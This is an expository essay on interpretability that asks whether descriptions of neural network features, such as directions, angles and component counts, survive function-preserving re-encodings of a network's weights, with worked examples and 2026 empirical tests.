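# Whether descriptions of neural network features can be made independent of the encoding

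## What it means for a description to depend on the encoding

A description or inference has the fault of representation dependence if its answer changes when someone writes the same thing down in a different way. Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, define the fault formally for reasoning about probabilities, and they begin with a shift from feet to metres. A person six feet tall is also 1.83 metres tall, and no conclusion about the person should depend on the choice of unit. Descriptions of artificial neural networks can have the same fault. A network's internal states are long lists of numbers, and the fault is harder to spot there because the numbers have no labelled units of measurement. Many different lists, each with matching internal settings, produce exactly the same behaviour, so a statement about the numbers may describe the network itself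 or only one arbitrary way of writing it down.

### Layers, activations and features

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. The input, say an image or a stretch of text, enters as one list, and each stage of the calculation, called a layer, turns the list it receives into a new one. Most of this is multiplication and addition. Each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones plus a constant; the multipliers are the weights and the constant is the bias. Training adjusts weights and biases little by little until the outputs are good, and after that they normally stay put. Between the sums, a layer usually applies some simple nonlinear function to each number separately, for instance one that replaces every negative number with zero. In a survey of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from its internal calculations, Barez, Wu and colleagues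 (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a common block of this kind as

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

where $h$ is the incoming list, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of weights (matrices), $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the biases, and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function.

A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a particular input. If there are 500 of them, they can be treated as a point in a 500-dimensional space, called the activation space. A direction in that space specifies the proportions in which to combine the numbers. A basis is a set of directions, one for each dimension, that together can specify the position of any point. The default basis has one axis for each number, that is, for each "neuron", but any other basis can describe the same points.

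Directions matter because researchers often find one that corresponds to a property of the input. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of furriness: when a layer's activations lie far along the furriness direction, the network is representing the input as strongly involving fur. Single neurons would be more convenient, but many respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that neurons in large language models rarely seem to match one clean property.

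"Feature" is the usual word for what such a direction stands for, but it has no universally accepted definition. Elhage and colleagues consider three. A feature could be any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" would count as much as "cat" and "car". It could be any property that humans understand, but a network might detect something real that humans have no concept for. The third definition, which they use but concede is slightly circular, is a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Barez and colleagues instead define a feature as something inside the network, a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects how the network behaves with respect to it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four kinds of internal object that are called features: neurons,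 directions, entries in a learned list of directions, and parts of a circuit.

The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* borrows a distinction from philosophy that clears up some of this confusion. The content of a representation is the property in the world or in the input that it represents, and the vehicle is whatever inside the system carries that content. It is simplest to use "feature" for the content and to call the direction its vehicle. Changing a network's internal coordinates changes the list of numbers that makes up the furriness direction, but it doesn't change furriness, which is a property of images.

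### One network, many encodings

Call one particular way of writing a network's internal states as numbers, with weights to match, an encoding. To get from one encoding to another, take the activations $h$ at some layer, and suppose the next layer begins by computing $Wh$. Pick any matrix $A$ that has an inverse. Replace $h$ with $Ah$, and replace $W$ with $WA^{-1}$. Then

$$(WA^{-1})(Ah) = Wh$$

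and the next layer receives exactly what it received before. The layer in front now has to produce $Ah$. If it used to compute $h = Vx + b$ from its own input $x$, it needs the weights $AV$ and the bias $Ab$. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, write out the same cancellation for a whole two-layer linear network. An invertible change of this sort, undone by the next layer, is a re-encoding.

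Let the activations be $h = (3, 1)$ and let the next layer have weights $(2, -1)$, so that it computes $2\cdot 3 - 1\cdot 1 = 5$. Now let $A$ add the second activation to the first and leave the second unchanged. The activations become $(4, 1)$. If the weights are changed to $(2, -3)$ to compensate, the next layer still computes $2\cdot 4 - 3\cdot 1 = 5$.

Suppose that in the first encoding, the first neuron tracks fur and the second tracks whiskers. An investigator would report two clean neurons, with the two feature directions at right angles. In the second encoding, the first neuron responds to both fur and whiskers, and the feature directions are 45 degrees apart. The investigator would now report a mixed neuron and two overlapping features, even though the network gives the same output for every possible input under both encodings.

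In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) changed the encoding of a small trained network that classifies images of digits by multiplying its hidden activations by an invertible matrix and correcting the final layer to match. Every prediction stayed the same. The cosine similarity between pairs of activation lists, which measures how alike their directions are on a scale from −1 to 1, changed by 0.13 on average. Cain also compared each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after, and reports that roughly 28% of the inputs in the two lists combined appeared in only one of them, which means about two of the ten neighbours were replaced. In a network trained on small colour photographs, cosine similarity changed less, by 0.05, but about as many neighbours were replaced. So a claim such as "the network treats these two images as similar" can hold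 in one encoding and fail in another that gives the same predictions.

In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) allow changes of coordinates, as well as adding neurons whose effects cancel out and duplicating existing neurons. They compare networks using a table of how similar each network's responses are for every pair of inputs. These tables can be nearly uncorrelated for networks that compute exactly the same function, and highly correlated for networks that compute different functions.

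Some networks restrict which matrix $A$ can be used. A nonlinear function that acts on each number separately ties a layer to its own axes, because most changes of coordinates made before the function cannot be undone by a matrix after it. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. They note that an arbitrary invertible matrix followed by its inverse gives an identical model with different axes when no such function comes between the two, as with the lists of numbers that represent words at the input of a language model.

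Some claims about a trained network describe only its particular weights, so it doesn't matter whether they would hold under another encoding. "Neuron 12 responds to fur" can be true in this sense. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, requires a measurement to stay the same under re-encoding if it is interpreted as a property of the function the model computes, but not if it is only meant to describe one choice of coordinates. Published claims about features tend to be about the function, or at least readers take them that way.

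### A gate that is both AND and OR

*The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) uses an electronic gate with two inputs and one output as a simple example of the problem. Each wire carries either a low voltage, between 0.2 and 0.7 volts, or a high one, between 1.0 and 1.5 volts. The output is high when both inputs are high, and low otherwise. This is a complete physical description of the gate at the level of detail a voltmeter gives.

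We can say what the gate computes only after choosing which voltage means 1 (true) and which means 0 (false). The first three columns below give the voltages, and the last two give the truth table under each choice.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | High means 1: AND | Low means 1: OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
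| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

In the fourth column, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is AND. In the fifth, it is 1 when at least one input is 1, which is OR. The device is the same in both cases. Fresco and colleagues call this the indeterminacy of computation. They trace the observation to the engineer Ralph Slutz, around 1950, and name the philosopher Oron Shagrir as the leading figure in the long discussion of it since.

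Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, distinguish this case, in which the labels are swapped, from a similar one. If a device has three voltage ranges, grouping the middle range with the low one gives a different two-state device from grouping it with the high one. Grouping discards information and so has no inverse, which means that, unlike swapping the labels, it is not a re-encoding. They say that the AND table and the OR table do not differ at all from a functional point of view.

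In both tables, three of the four input patterns produce one output and the fourth produces the other. In the physical device, that fourth pattern is high–high, whatever labels the voltages are given. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) bases a general reply on this kind of fact. It argues that an observer supplies labels such as "1" for a voltage or "cat" for a hidden list of numbers, but that the labelling "does not make the gate switch," and the way one state causes the next is a property of the system.

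Fresco and colleagues think an investigator who settles for saying that the gate computes "either AND or OR" has given up too soon. That description predicts the gate's behaviour perfectly well, but it is less informative than either answer alone. They advise looking at the gate's surroundings for a reason to prefer one reading.

Looking at the surrounding parts of a neural network may not settle how to read a unit, because re-encoding the unit changes those parts too. The same thing happens with logic gates. Since "x AND y" is equivalent to "NOT (NOT x OR NOT y)", an engineer can replace an AND gate inside a circuit with an OR gate by adding inverters to its two inputs and its output, and the circuit as a whole behaves as before. A network can do this without extra parts. If an earlier layer starts supplying $1 - h$ instead of $h$, the later layer that reads it can compensate by changing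 the sign of one weight and adjusting one bias. The altered neighbours then fit the new reading as well as the original neighbours fitted the old one. The meaning stays fixed only at the network's real inputs and outputs, where the numbers stand for pixels or words.

### Symmetry groups, orbits and invariants

A symmetry group is a set of re-encodings that someone has decided to treat as equivalent, in which doing two in a row or reversing one gives a re-encoding that is also in the set. The gate's group has two members, "leave the labels alone" and "swap 0 and 1 on all three wires". The swap reverses itself, since doing it twice restores the original labels. For a network, Zhao and colleagues require every member $g$ to leave the function $f$ unchanged for every input $x$ and every setting $\theta$ of the weights and biases: $f(g\cdot\theta, x) = f(\theta, x)$.

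The orbit of an encoding is everything the group can turn it into. The orbit of the AND table is the pair {AND, OR}. Swapping 0 and 1 in the table for NOT gives NOT again, so its orbit has a single member and no indeterminacy arises. Such functions are uncommon. By Fresco and colleagues' formula, they make up 4 of the 16 functions of two inputs and one in 65,536 functions of five inputs.

An invariant is a quantity with the same value at every point of an orbit. The number of 1s in the output column is not an invariant, since it is 1 for AND and 3 for OR. Whether exactly one input pattern gives a different output from the other three is an invariant, and 8 of the 16 gates have such a pattern. If the two inputs in that pattern must also be equal, four gates remain: AND, OR and their negations. If the output for that pattern must also equal its inputs, only AND and OR remain. No further invariant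 could separate those two, since they lie in the same orbit.

A procedure is equivariant when re-encoding its input re-encodes its result in the same way. For example, "name the input pattern whose output differs from the other three" returns 1, 1 for AND and 0, 0 for OR. Swapping 0 and 1 turns one table into the other and one answer into the other, so both answers refer to the same row of voltages. The procedure "go through the patterns in counting order and name the first whose output is 1" is not equivariant. It returns 1, 1 for AND but 0, 1 for OR, where equivariance would require 0, 0. This procedure is representation-dependent in the bad sense, because its two answers refer to different physical situations and relabelling cannot reconcile them.

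Much of what researchers do with feature directions is equivariant at best. If the direction $v$ represents furriness in one encoding, $Av$ represents it in the other. Researchers can push the network towards fur by adding a multiple $\alpha$ of $v$ to the activations $h$, a technique called steering. Adding $\alpha Av$ in the other encoding has exactly the same effect, since $A(h + \alpha v) = Ah + \alpha Av$. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same substitution. A successful steering experiment therefore shows that a direction has an effect in the encoding used, but it gives no reason to think that encoding is better than another, because a corresponding direction works equally well in every other encoding.

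To try to remove the arbitrary part, we can keep only what all the encodings in an orbit share, or average a quantity over the orbit. No re-encoding in the group can change either result, but the result may not be informative. For example, the number of 1s in the output column, averaged over AND and OR, is 2. The average is also 2 for any other two-input gate and its swapped partner, so it carries no information about which gate we have. Halpern and Koller found a similar problem in probabilistic reasoning. They proved that an inference procedure that is fully representation independent, and also ignores irrelevant information, can conclude essentially nothing beyond what logic already entails. They therefore required independence only under a restricted class of changes. The gate's other invariants were more informative than the average, narrowing sixteen possibilities to two, but the group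 there had only two members. A network can have infinitely many re-encodings, and how much of a description stays the same under them depends on which ones we count.

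## Deciding which encodings count as equivalent

Researchers are only partly free to choose the symmetry group. A network's architecture (the fixed plan of its layers, as opposed to its trained weights) permits some re-encodings exactly, and a claim about what the network computes has to hold under all of them. Researchers can also treat further encodings as equivalent, which makes a claim stronger but leaves fewer properties to make claims about.

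### What common architectures allow

Reordering the hidden units of the block $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, the neurons between its two weight matrices, doesn't change the block's output if each unit keeps its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. The second matrix then adds up the same terms in a different order. This holds whenever $\sigma$ treats all units the same way, so the number in "neuron 12" is an arbitrary label.

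Any further freedom depends on $\sigma$. ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, satisfies $\sigma(cz) = c\,\sigma(z)$ for every positive $c$, so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ leaves the network's function unchanged. Zhao and colleagues' catalogue of such symmetries also includes sign flips for tanh, an S-shaped function with $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$. GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, has neither property, and Kim (2026) points out in *Same Function, Different Trajectory* that rescaling a GELU unit changes the network's function. In SwiGLU, a design that multiplies one set of units by another, rescaling preserves the function only for the set that skips the nonlinear function. So whether one unit responds twice as strongly as another depends on the choice of encoding in a ReLU network, but might not in a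 GELU network.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, offer far more freedom. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word), and its attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's. A head multiplies the receiving token's list $x$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, $q = W_Q x$, and multiplies a possible source token's list $y$ by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key, $k = W_K y$. The larger the dot product $q^\top k$ is relative to those for other sources, the more the head copies from that source.

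Now take any invertible matrix $A$. Replace $W_Q$ with $AW_Q$ and $W_K$ with $A^{-\top}W_K$, where $A^{-\top}$ is the inverse of $A$ with its rows and columns exchanged. The new score is

$$(Aq)^\top (A^{-\top}k) = q^\top A^\top A^{-\top} k = q^\top k$$

which is the old score. The head copies the same amounts from the same places. A similar cancellation applies to the values, the lists that a head actually copies, because another matrix multiplies them on their way out. Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, proved that these two changes, together with reordering the heads, are the only ones that leave the function of a plain attention layer intact. Their theorem assumes that the paired matrices have products of the highest rank their sizes allow, and that no two heads share the same query–key product. They expect both conditions to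 hold in practice, since training starts from random weights.

If a head's queries have 64 numbers, $A$ has 64 × 64 = 4,096 free entries, and the values add another 4,096. The smallest GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has 144 such heads, so its weights can change in about 1.18 million independent directions without affecting its outputs. van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, also counts rotations of the model's main internal list, described below, and gets 1,473,409 directions, or 1.3% of the number of parameters. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, tested GPT-2 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that permitted changes preserved the outputs to machine precision, while forbidden changes caused large errors.

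### Rotary position encoding

Many newer models, including the LLaMA and Qwen families, have a smaller group for queries and keys because they use rotary position encoding, which marks a token's position by rotating its query and key vectors. It splits the numbers in each vector into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates each plane at its own speed as the position increases. The score for two tokens $\tau$ positions apart becomes $q^\top R(\tau)k$, where $R(\tau)$ combines all the rotations.

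Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, work out which changes remain. Suppose the queries change by $A$ and the keys by $B$. Every score stays the same only if

$$A^\top R(\tau)\,B = R(\tau) \quad\text{for every } \tau.$$

At $\tau = 0$ nothing rotates, so $A^\top B$ must be the identity, which means $B = A^{-\top}$ as before. Substituting this gives $R(\tau)B = BR(\tau)$, so the change to the keys must commute with every rotation. When the planes all rotate at different speeds, the only matrices that commute with every rotation are those that rotate and scale each plane separately. That leaves one angle and one scale for each plane, or 64 free numbers for a 64-number key instead of 4,096. The values don't rotate, so their group stays the same size. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* finds that the older sinusoidal encoding leaves the symmetries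 of plain attention unchanged.

### The residual stream

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, a running total stored as a list of numbers for each token, and later layers read from it. Because the layers share this stream, any change of coordinates has to be the same in every layer. A normalisation step rescales the numbers before each layer reads them, which limits the possible changes of coordinates.

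RMSNorm divides the list by the root mean square of its entries, which is proportional to its length. A rotation $Q$ (counting reflections as rotations) doesn't change lengths, so rotating before normalising gives the same result as rotating after. The next weight matrix can then undo the rotation. *SliceGPT* (2024) uses this to rotate a model's internals before deleting parts of them. An invertible matrix that stretches some directions more than others would change the lengths of different inputs by different factors, and a fixed matrix later in the model couldn't correct for that.

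LayerNorm, the older step, subtracts the average of the entries before it divides. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the all-ones direction, $(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$, because the subtraction removes whatever lies along it. According to van Nierop's derivation, the remaining rotations are those that leave this direction fixed.

In practice, however, RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called its gain, and a rotation mixes coordinates that have different gains. Sweeney (2026) proves in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that if the gains are left in place and no two coordinates share the same gains at every normalisation step, the only permitted relabellings are reorderings and sign flips. The gains distinguished all the coordinates in this way in five public models. With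 LayerNorm, the coordinates can also be reordered, but their signs can only be flipped all at once. In tests, permitted relabellings of seven models changed their raw output scores by at most 0.00013, whereas flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed its scores by 105.8.

Multiplying the gains into the next weight matrix allows all the rotations again without changing the outputs. So the smaller group is right for moving a list of coordinates between two files in the standard format, but a description of what the network computes should use the larger one. The restriction under LayerNorm also comes partly from the format. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi et al., 2025) expresses LayerNorm as RMSNorm preceded by a matrix that subtracts the average. Once the neighbouring weights have absorbed that matrix, any rotation is possible.

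| Place in the network | Design | Exact re-encodings |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | GELU | reordering |
| Hidden units | ReLU | reordering; multiplying each unit by a positive number |
| Hidden units | tanh | reordering; flipping the sign of any unit |
| Queries and keys | no rotary encoding | any invertible matrix, with the opposite change on the other side |
| Queries and keys | rotary encoding | turning and stretching each plane separately |
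| Values | either | any invertible matrix |
| Residual stream | RMSNorm, gains absorbed | all rotations |
| Residual stream | LayerNorm, gains absorbed, average still subtracted | rotations that fix the all-ones direction |
| Residual stream | RMSNorm, gains in place | reordering; flipping the sign of any coordinate |

### A ladder of larger groups

A researcher can also choose a group for its simplicity. Yao and colleagues order three common groups from smallest to largest, each made up of maps of the form $h \mapsto Ah + t$, where $t$ is a fixed shift. Isometries allow only rotations and shifts. Similarities also allow multiplying everything by one positive number. Affine maps allow any invertible $A$.

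Suppose a network represents fur and whiskers as directions in its activation space. An isometry preserves the distance between the activations for two photographs. A similarity can scale that distance, but it preserves ratios of distances and the angle between the fur and whisker directions. An invertible affine map can change the angle to almost any value, but it preserves straight lines and the number of dimensions that a set of activations spans. If adding fur to an animal shifts the activations by the same step from every starting point, that also remains true after an affine map. Smooth bijections with smooth inverses form a far larger group. They can bend straight lines, but a closed loop, such as the circle in which some language models arrange the days of the week, stays a closed loop.

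The group of transformations that an architecture allows doesn't always match one of the groups on this ladder. Rescaling ReLU units stretches each axis by its own factor, which is neither an isometry nor a similarity, so the smallest group on the ladder that contains these rescalings is the affine group. But an affine map can change facts that ReLU rescaling preserves, such as which units are at zero for a given input. Someone who knows the exact group can therefore say more by using it than by using the next larger group on the ladder.

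Treating too large a group of re-encodings as equivalent can hide structure that matters to the model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* raises a similar objection to *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), which uses "symmetry" in a different sense, for conditions relative to a human user, such as the user being able to predict the model's outputs. The objection is that favouring symmetries that suit people may lead researchers to overlook structure that matters to the model but doesn't respect those symmetries. Similarly, if a researcher treats all encodings of the residual stream related by affine maps as equivalent, the description omits relative lengths, although RMSNorm computes a length at every step.

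### Four things a claim has to specify

Yao and colleagues turn the choice of group into a requirement on how researchers state results. Their subject is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions. They argue that it is really a family of hypotheses, which differ in what counts as the same representation. To say which one is meant, a researcher has to specify four things:

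- the group $G$ of changes that count as mere re-description;
- the kind of object $M$ that the claim concerns, such as a direction or a subspace, and how $G$ acts on it;
- the procedure $F$ that extracts the object from the activations;
- the predicate $P$, which is what the researcher says is true of the object.

The procedure $F$ must be equivariant and the predicate $P$ invariant under the group $G$, meaning that $F(g\cdot\phi) = g\cdot F(\phi)$ and $P(g\cdot m) = P(m)$ for every $g$ in $G$. Here $\phi$ is the function from inputs to activations and $m$ is an object in $M$. $G$ must also contain every change that the architecture already allows where the researcher reads the activations.

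One example is the claim that the fur and whisker directions are at right angles. A common way to find the fur direction is to subtract the average activation over images without fur from the average over images with fur. An affine map changes both averages in the same way and the shift $t$ cancels, so this procedure is equivariant under the whole affine group. The predicate "at right angles" is invariant only under similarities, so the whole claim is invariant under similarities at most. That is enough for the residual stream of an RMSNorm network, where the architecture allows rotations, but not for the queries of an attention head.

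Requiring $G$ to act on the object exposes a common mistake. A linear probe is a list of weights $w$ used to read a feature from the activations $h$ by computing $w^\top h$. A steering vector $v$ is a list of the same length, and researchers often compare the two or swap one for the other. But when $h$ becomes $Ah$ and $v$ becomes $Av$, the probe has to become $A^{-\top}w$ to give the same reading. Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, the only rule for converting probes into steering vectors that respects every invertible $A$ is the useless one that turns every probe into zero. Under isometries the conversion is legitimate, since $A^{-\top} = A$ for a rotation. Under similarities it works only for directions, because lengths scale differently.

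Yao and colleagues admit that anyone can meet the first condition by choosing a tiny group or claiming very little, so they measure the strength of a claim by the largest group under which it holds. The second condition stops a researcher from making $G$ small enough to protect a favoured result.

### No fixed inner product among queries and keys

Their best example of that second condition has a proof of one line. Lengths and angles both come from an inner product, a rule $b(v, w)$ that takes two lists, gives a number, and is linear in each. The ordinary dot product is one. Suppose some such rule among the queries of a plain attention head stayed the same under every permitted re-encoding. Multiplying all queries by a positive number $c$, and dividing all keys by $c$, is permitted. So

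$$b(v, w) = b(cv, cw) = c^2\,b(v, w) \quad\text{for every } c > 0$$

and the only way to satisfy this is $b(v, w) = 0$ for all $v$ and $w$. A rule that always gives zero measures nothing.

This argument rules out dot products and lengths, but not yet angles. The cosine of an angle is a dot product divided by two lengths, so the factor $c^2$ cancels. To change an angle, a re-encoding has to stretch some directions more than others. For example, the lists $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are at right angles. Doubling the first coordinate turns them into $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$, whose cosine is $3/5$, an angle of about 53 degrees. The same stretch is possible with rotary encoding when the two coordinates come from different planes, because each plane still has its own scale.

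KeyDiff, a method for saving memory in language models, uses the cosine similarity between tokens' keys to decide which stored tokens to discard. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that it works, but they point out that two weight settings that compute the same function can lead it to discard different tokens, so the cosines can't explain what the attention head computes. The dot product of a query with a key is the same under both settings, because the changes to the query and the key cancel out.

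### The objection that training returns one set of weights

A researcher studying a trained model has one actual set of weights, and can fairly object that the geometry of those weights is a fact, even if other weights would compute the same function. Yao and colleagues accept this, but argue that a property that varies across equivalent encodings belongs to the weights together with the procedure that produced them. Anyone who attributes it to more than one training run must show that it recurs across runs and random seeds.

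The objection should be taken seriously partly because the encoding affects what a network learns next. Kim took a partly trained language model of 124 million parameters, enlarged some matrices, shrank their partners to compensate, and resumed training. The loss barely changed at the restart, but by the end, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 3.78 higher than in a control run. The usual training algorithms do not adjust for the rescaling. Adam, for instance, changes both matrices by roughly the same numerical amount, which is too little for the enlarged one and too much for the shrunken one. Kim proves that no standard algorithm keeps two such models equivalent if they share a learning rate. Rebalancing the matrices brought perplexity to within 0.02 of the control. Anyone predicting how a network will train further therefore has good reason to study its actual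 weights.

Training also seems to produce some equivalent encodings more often than others. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) calculated the factors that would make paired matrices in eight public models equal in size. All the factors were between 0.837 and 1.077, although any positive number would give an equivalent network. A single factor per pair can't show whether angles between keys are equally regular. The weights that people download may also differ from those that training produced. Kim notes that common compression methods rescale or rotate a model's internals because doing so leaves the outputs unchanged.

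Yao and colleagues' answer is sound, but recurrence across seeds is weaker support than it may seem. The runs may all share a training algorithm and a method of setting the initial weights, and the geometry may recur for that reason alone. The geometry would then be a real property of networks trained that way, but an engineer could still remove it from any one of them by multiplying a few matrices, without changing the network's outputs.

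### Different networks with equal outputs

A re-encoding rewrites one network, so the old and new activations correspond exactly at every layer. Two separately trained networks may give the same outputs without this correspondence, because they may reach them through different intermediate steps. A symmetry group of exact re-encodings doesn't cover that case.

For the last layer, a theorem does. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider networks that choose among possible answers $y$ with probabilities

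$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)}$$

where $f(x)$ is the list of activations just before the final weights, and $g(y)$ is the list of final weights for answer $y$. Many classifiers and language models have this form. Suppose a second network, with $f'$ and $g'$, gives the same probabilities for every input. Pick two answers, $a$ and $b$, and divide the probability of one by that of the other. The sum in the denominator cancels, and taking logarithms leaves

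$$\big(g'(a) - g'(b)\big)^\top f'(x) = \big(g(a) - g(b)\big)^\top f(x).$$

If $f(x)$ has $M$ numbers, collect $M$ such pairs of answers, and let the differences be the columns of two square matrices, $L'$ and $L$. Then $L'^\top f'(x) = L^\top f(x)$. If both matrices have inverses,

$$f'(x) = (L'^\top)^{-1} L^\top f(x).$$

The matrix in front of $f(x)$ is the same for every input, so the activations of the two networks differ only by an invertible linear map. The outputs therefore determine the last layer only up to such a map, which does not fix the angle between two feature directions in that layer.

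The matrices can have inverses only if there are at least $M + 1$ possible answers. A language model that chooses among tens of thousands of tokens easily meets this condition, but the theorem doesn't apply to a classifier with ten answers and 500 activations in its last hidden layer.

Real networks never agree perfectly, so Roeder and colleagues measured how closely a linear map could match one network's activations to another's. For pairs of networks they trained on small photographs, the match improved with more training, more data and larger networks. They also compared four GPT-2 models of different sizes and found that the last layers were more linearly related than three earlier layers. This result fits the theorem but doesn't test it directly, since the four models don't give equal outputs.

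The evidence for earlier layers is more mixed. Theus and colleagues re-encoded one of two independently trained transformers to match the other as closely as possible, then moved in a straight line from one set of weights to the other. They found little or no rise in error along the way, both for GPT-2 models and for transformers that classify images, which suggests that separately trained networks can be close to re-encodings of each other. Sweeney ran a harder test, trying to match individual coordinates of the residual stream. Models descended from the same base model kept nearly all their coordinates in place. Between separately trained models, a match for the whole stream failed on new data, and only 0.5% to 3.1% of coordinates had partners that stayed the same across sets of prompts.

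## Testing whether a result changes under re-encoding

Anyone who has a network's weights and knows which re-encodings its architecture permits can check whether a measurement depends on the encoding. They rewrite the network in an equivalent form, measure it again and compare the results. Two studies from 2026 did this at length. In August, Karasan tested a method that counts the significant components in a language model's activations. In November, Kim tested scores that engineers use to decide which attention heads matter. Both measurements changed with the encoding, and in each case a proof explains why.

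### The procedure

The studies differ in detail, but the test comes down to five steps:

1. Pick several re-encodings that the architecture permits exactly, from mild to drastic.
2. Rewrite the weights and run both versions of the network on the same inputs. If the outputs differ by more than rounding error, discard the run.
3. Take the measurement again with the same inputs and the same random seed. If the result ought to be equivariant, translate it before comparing: a direction $v$ should come back as $Av$, and head 3 may now be head 7.
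4. Compare the decisions that follow from the two results, case by case.
5. Go back to the original encoding and repeat the measurement with a new random seed, to see how much it changes by chance.

The output check matters because computers round numbers, so two mathematically identical versions of a network can produce different outputs. A change in the network could then be mistaken for a fault in the measurement. Kim recorded the largest change in any raw output score and the share of predictions that changed. No classifier's predictions changed, and among the language models the only exception was one GPT-2 test, in which 0.05% of the predicted tokens changed. Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers* that a common 16-bit number format can be too coarse for this work, because rounding alone could substantially alter the outputs of a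 re-encoded network.

Cha and colleagues studied neural fields, small networks that each store one image by returning the colour at any given position. Programs called readers examine such a network and name the object in its image. One reader, HiddenProbe, uses the field's hidden activations. When the researchers flipped the signs of hidden units and compensated in the next layer, 10.5% of HiddenProbe's answers on 10,000 small photographs changed. Its accuracy rose by only 0.1 percentage points because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so the answers have to be compared case by case.

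The control with a new seed is enough when a measurement is only slightly random, but it can mislead when the measurement is very random. Suppose a reader guesses evenly among six shapes in the original encoding and always answers "circle" in the new one. Two guesses in the original encoding disagree five times in six, and so do a guess and "circle", so the re-encoding seems to have changed nothing. Repeating the measurement in both encodings solves this problem. Cha and colleagues did so with two language models that read weights printed as text, collecting three answers per encoding for each of 60 shapes. Accuracy fell from 88.3% to 81.1% for one model and from 86.7% to 79.4% for the other. But a test of whether the answers as a whole had changed was inconclusive for both models, because three repeats give such a test little power.

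For simple measurements, a hand calculation can replace most of this work. Variance-based pruning shrinks a network by removing the hidden units whose activations vary least. In a ReLU network, tripling a unit's activations and dividing its outgoing weights by three changes nothing downstream, but it multiplies the unit's variance by nine. A unit with variance 1 then ranks above a unit with variance 4, so the method removes the second unit instead of the first. In *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, Asiaee (2026) rescaled units by factors between 0.01 and 100 and compared the sets of units that the method kept. The overlap (units in both sets divided by units in either) fell to 0.35, and random sets would give about a third. Multiplying each variance by the squared size of the unit's outgoing weights cancels the effect of rescaling, and with this change the method kept the same units in every version.

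### Counting components in five language models

Karasan's case comes from systems that look up documents before answering a question. The method under test tries to judge from a language model's activations whether the retrieved text contains the evidence needed.

The activations for one text form a table $X$, with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. The list of these variances, largest first, is the spectrum. Past some point in the list, the directions reflect noise rather than structure, and the analyst has to decide where that point is.

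Parallel analysis is a popular way to decide how many components are significant. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017), which studies why the method works, describes shuffling each column of the table separately. This keeps each coordinate's set of values but removes any relation between coordinates. The analyst repeats the shuffle many times (50 in Karasan's study) and computes a spectrum each time. The first component counts as significant if the largest variance in the real data exceeds nearly all of the largest variances from the shuffled tables. The analyst then compares the second-largest variances in the same way, and so on, stopping at the first component that fails. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) notes that the method began without any theoretical justification.

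The rest of the pipeline uses the count as the number of leading directions to keep. It measures how much of the answer's activations lies within those directions and classifies the text as containing the evidence if this score passes a threshold.

Karasan ran the pipeline on five models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. The texts came from company filings, scientific papers and a set of questions that require several documents to answer. Each question had one text with the evidence and one without. Karasan re-encoded each model's residual stream five times, each time with a rotation that the model's normalisation step allows. Across the five models and three text sources, this gave 75 comparisons of 100 texts each.

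In the median comparison, 79% of the texts received a different component count. The changes were mostly small, with a median of 2 on counts of around 39, but in the median comparison they reversed 26% of the final decisions about whether a text contained the evidence. Karasan set the thresholds on the original encoding and did not adjust them afterwards, so part of that 26% could come from a general shift in the scores, which a new threshold would correct. A new threshold cannot correct a change of order, though, and for 10% of the questions in the median comparison, the text that had scored higher now scored lower.

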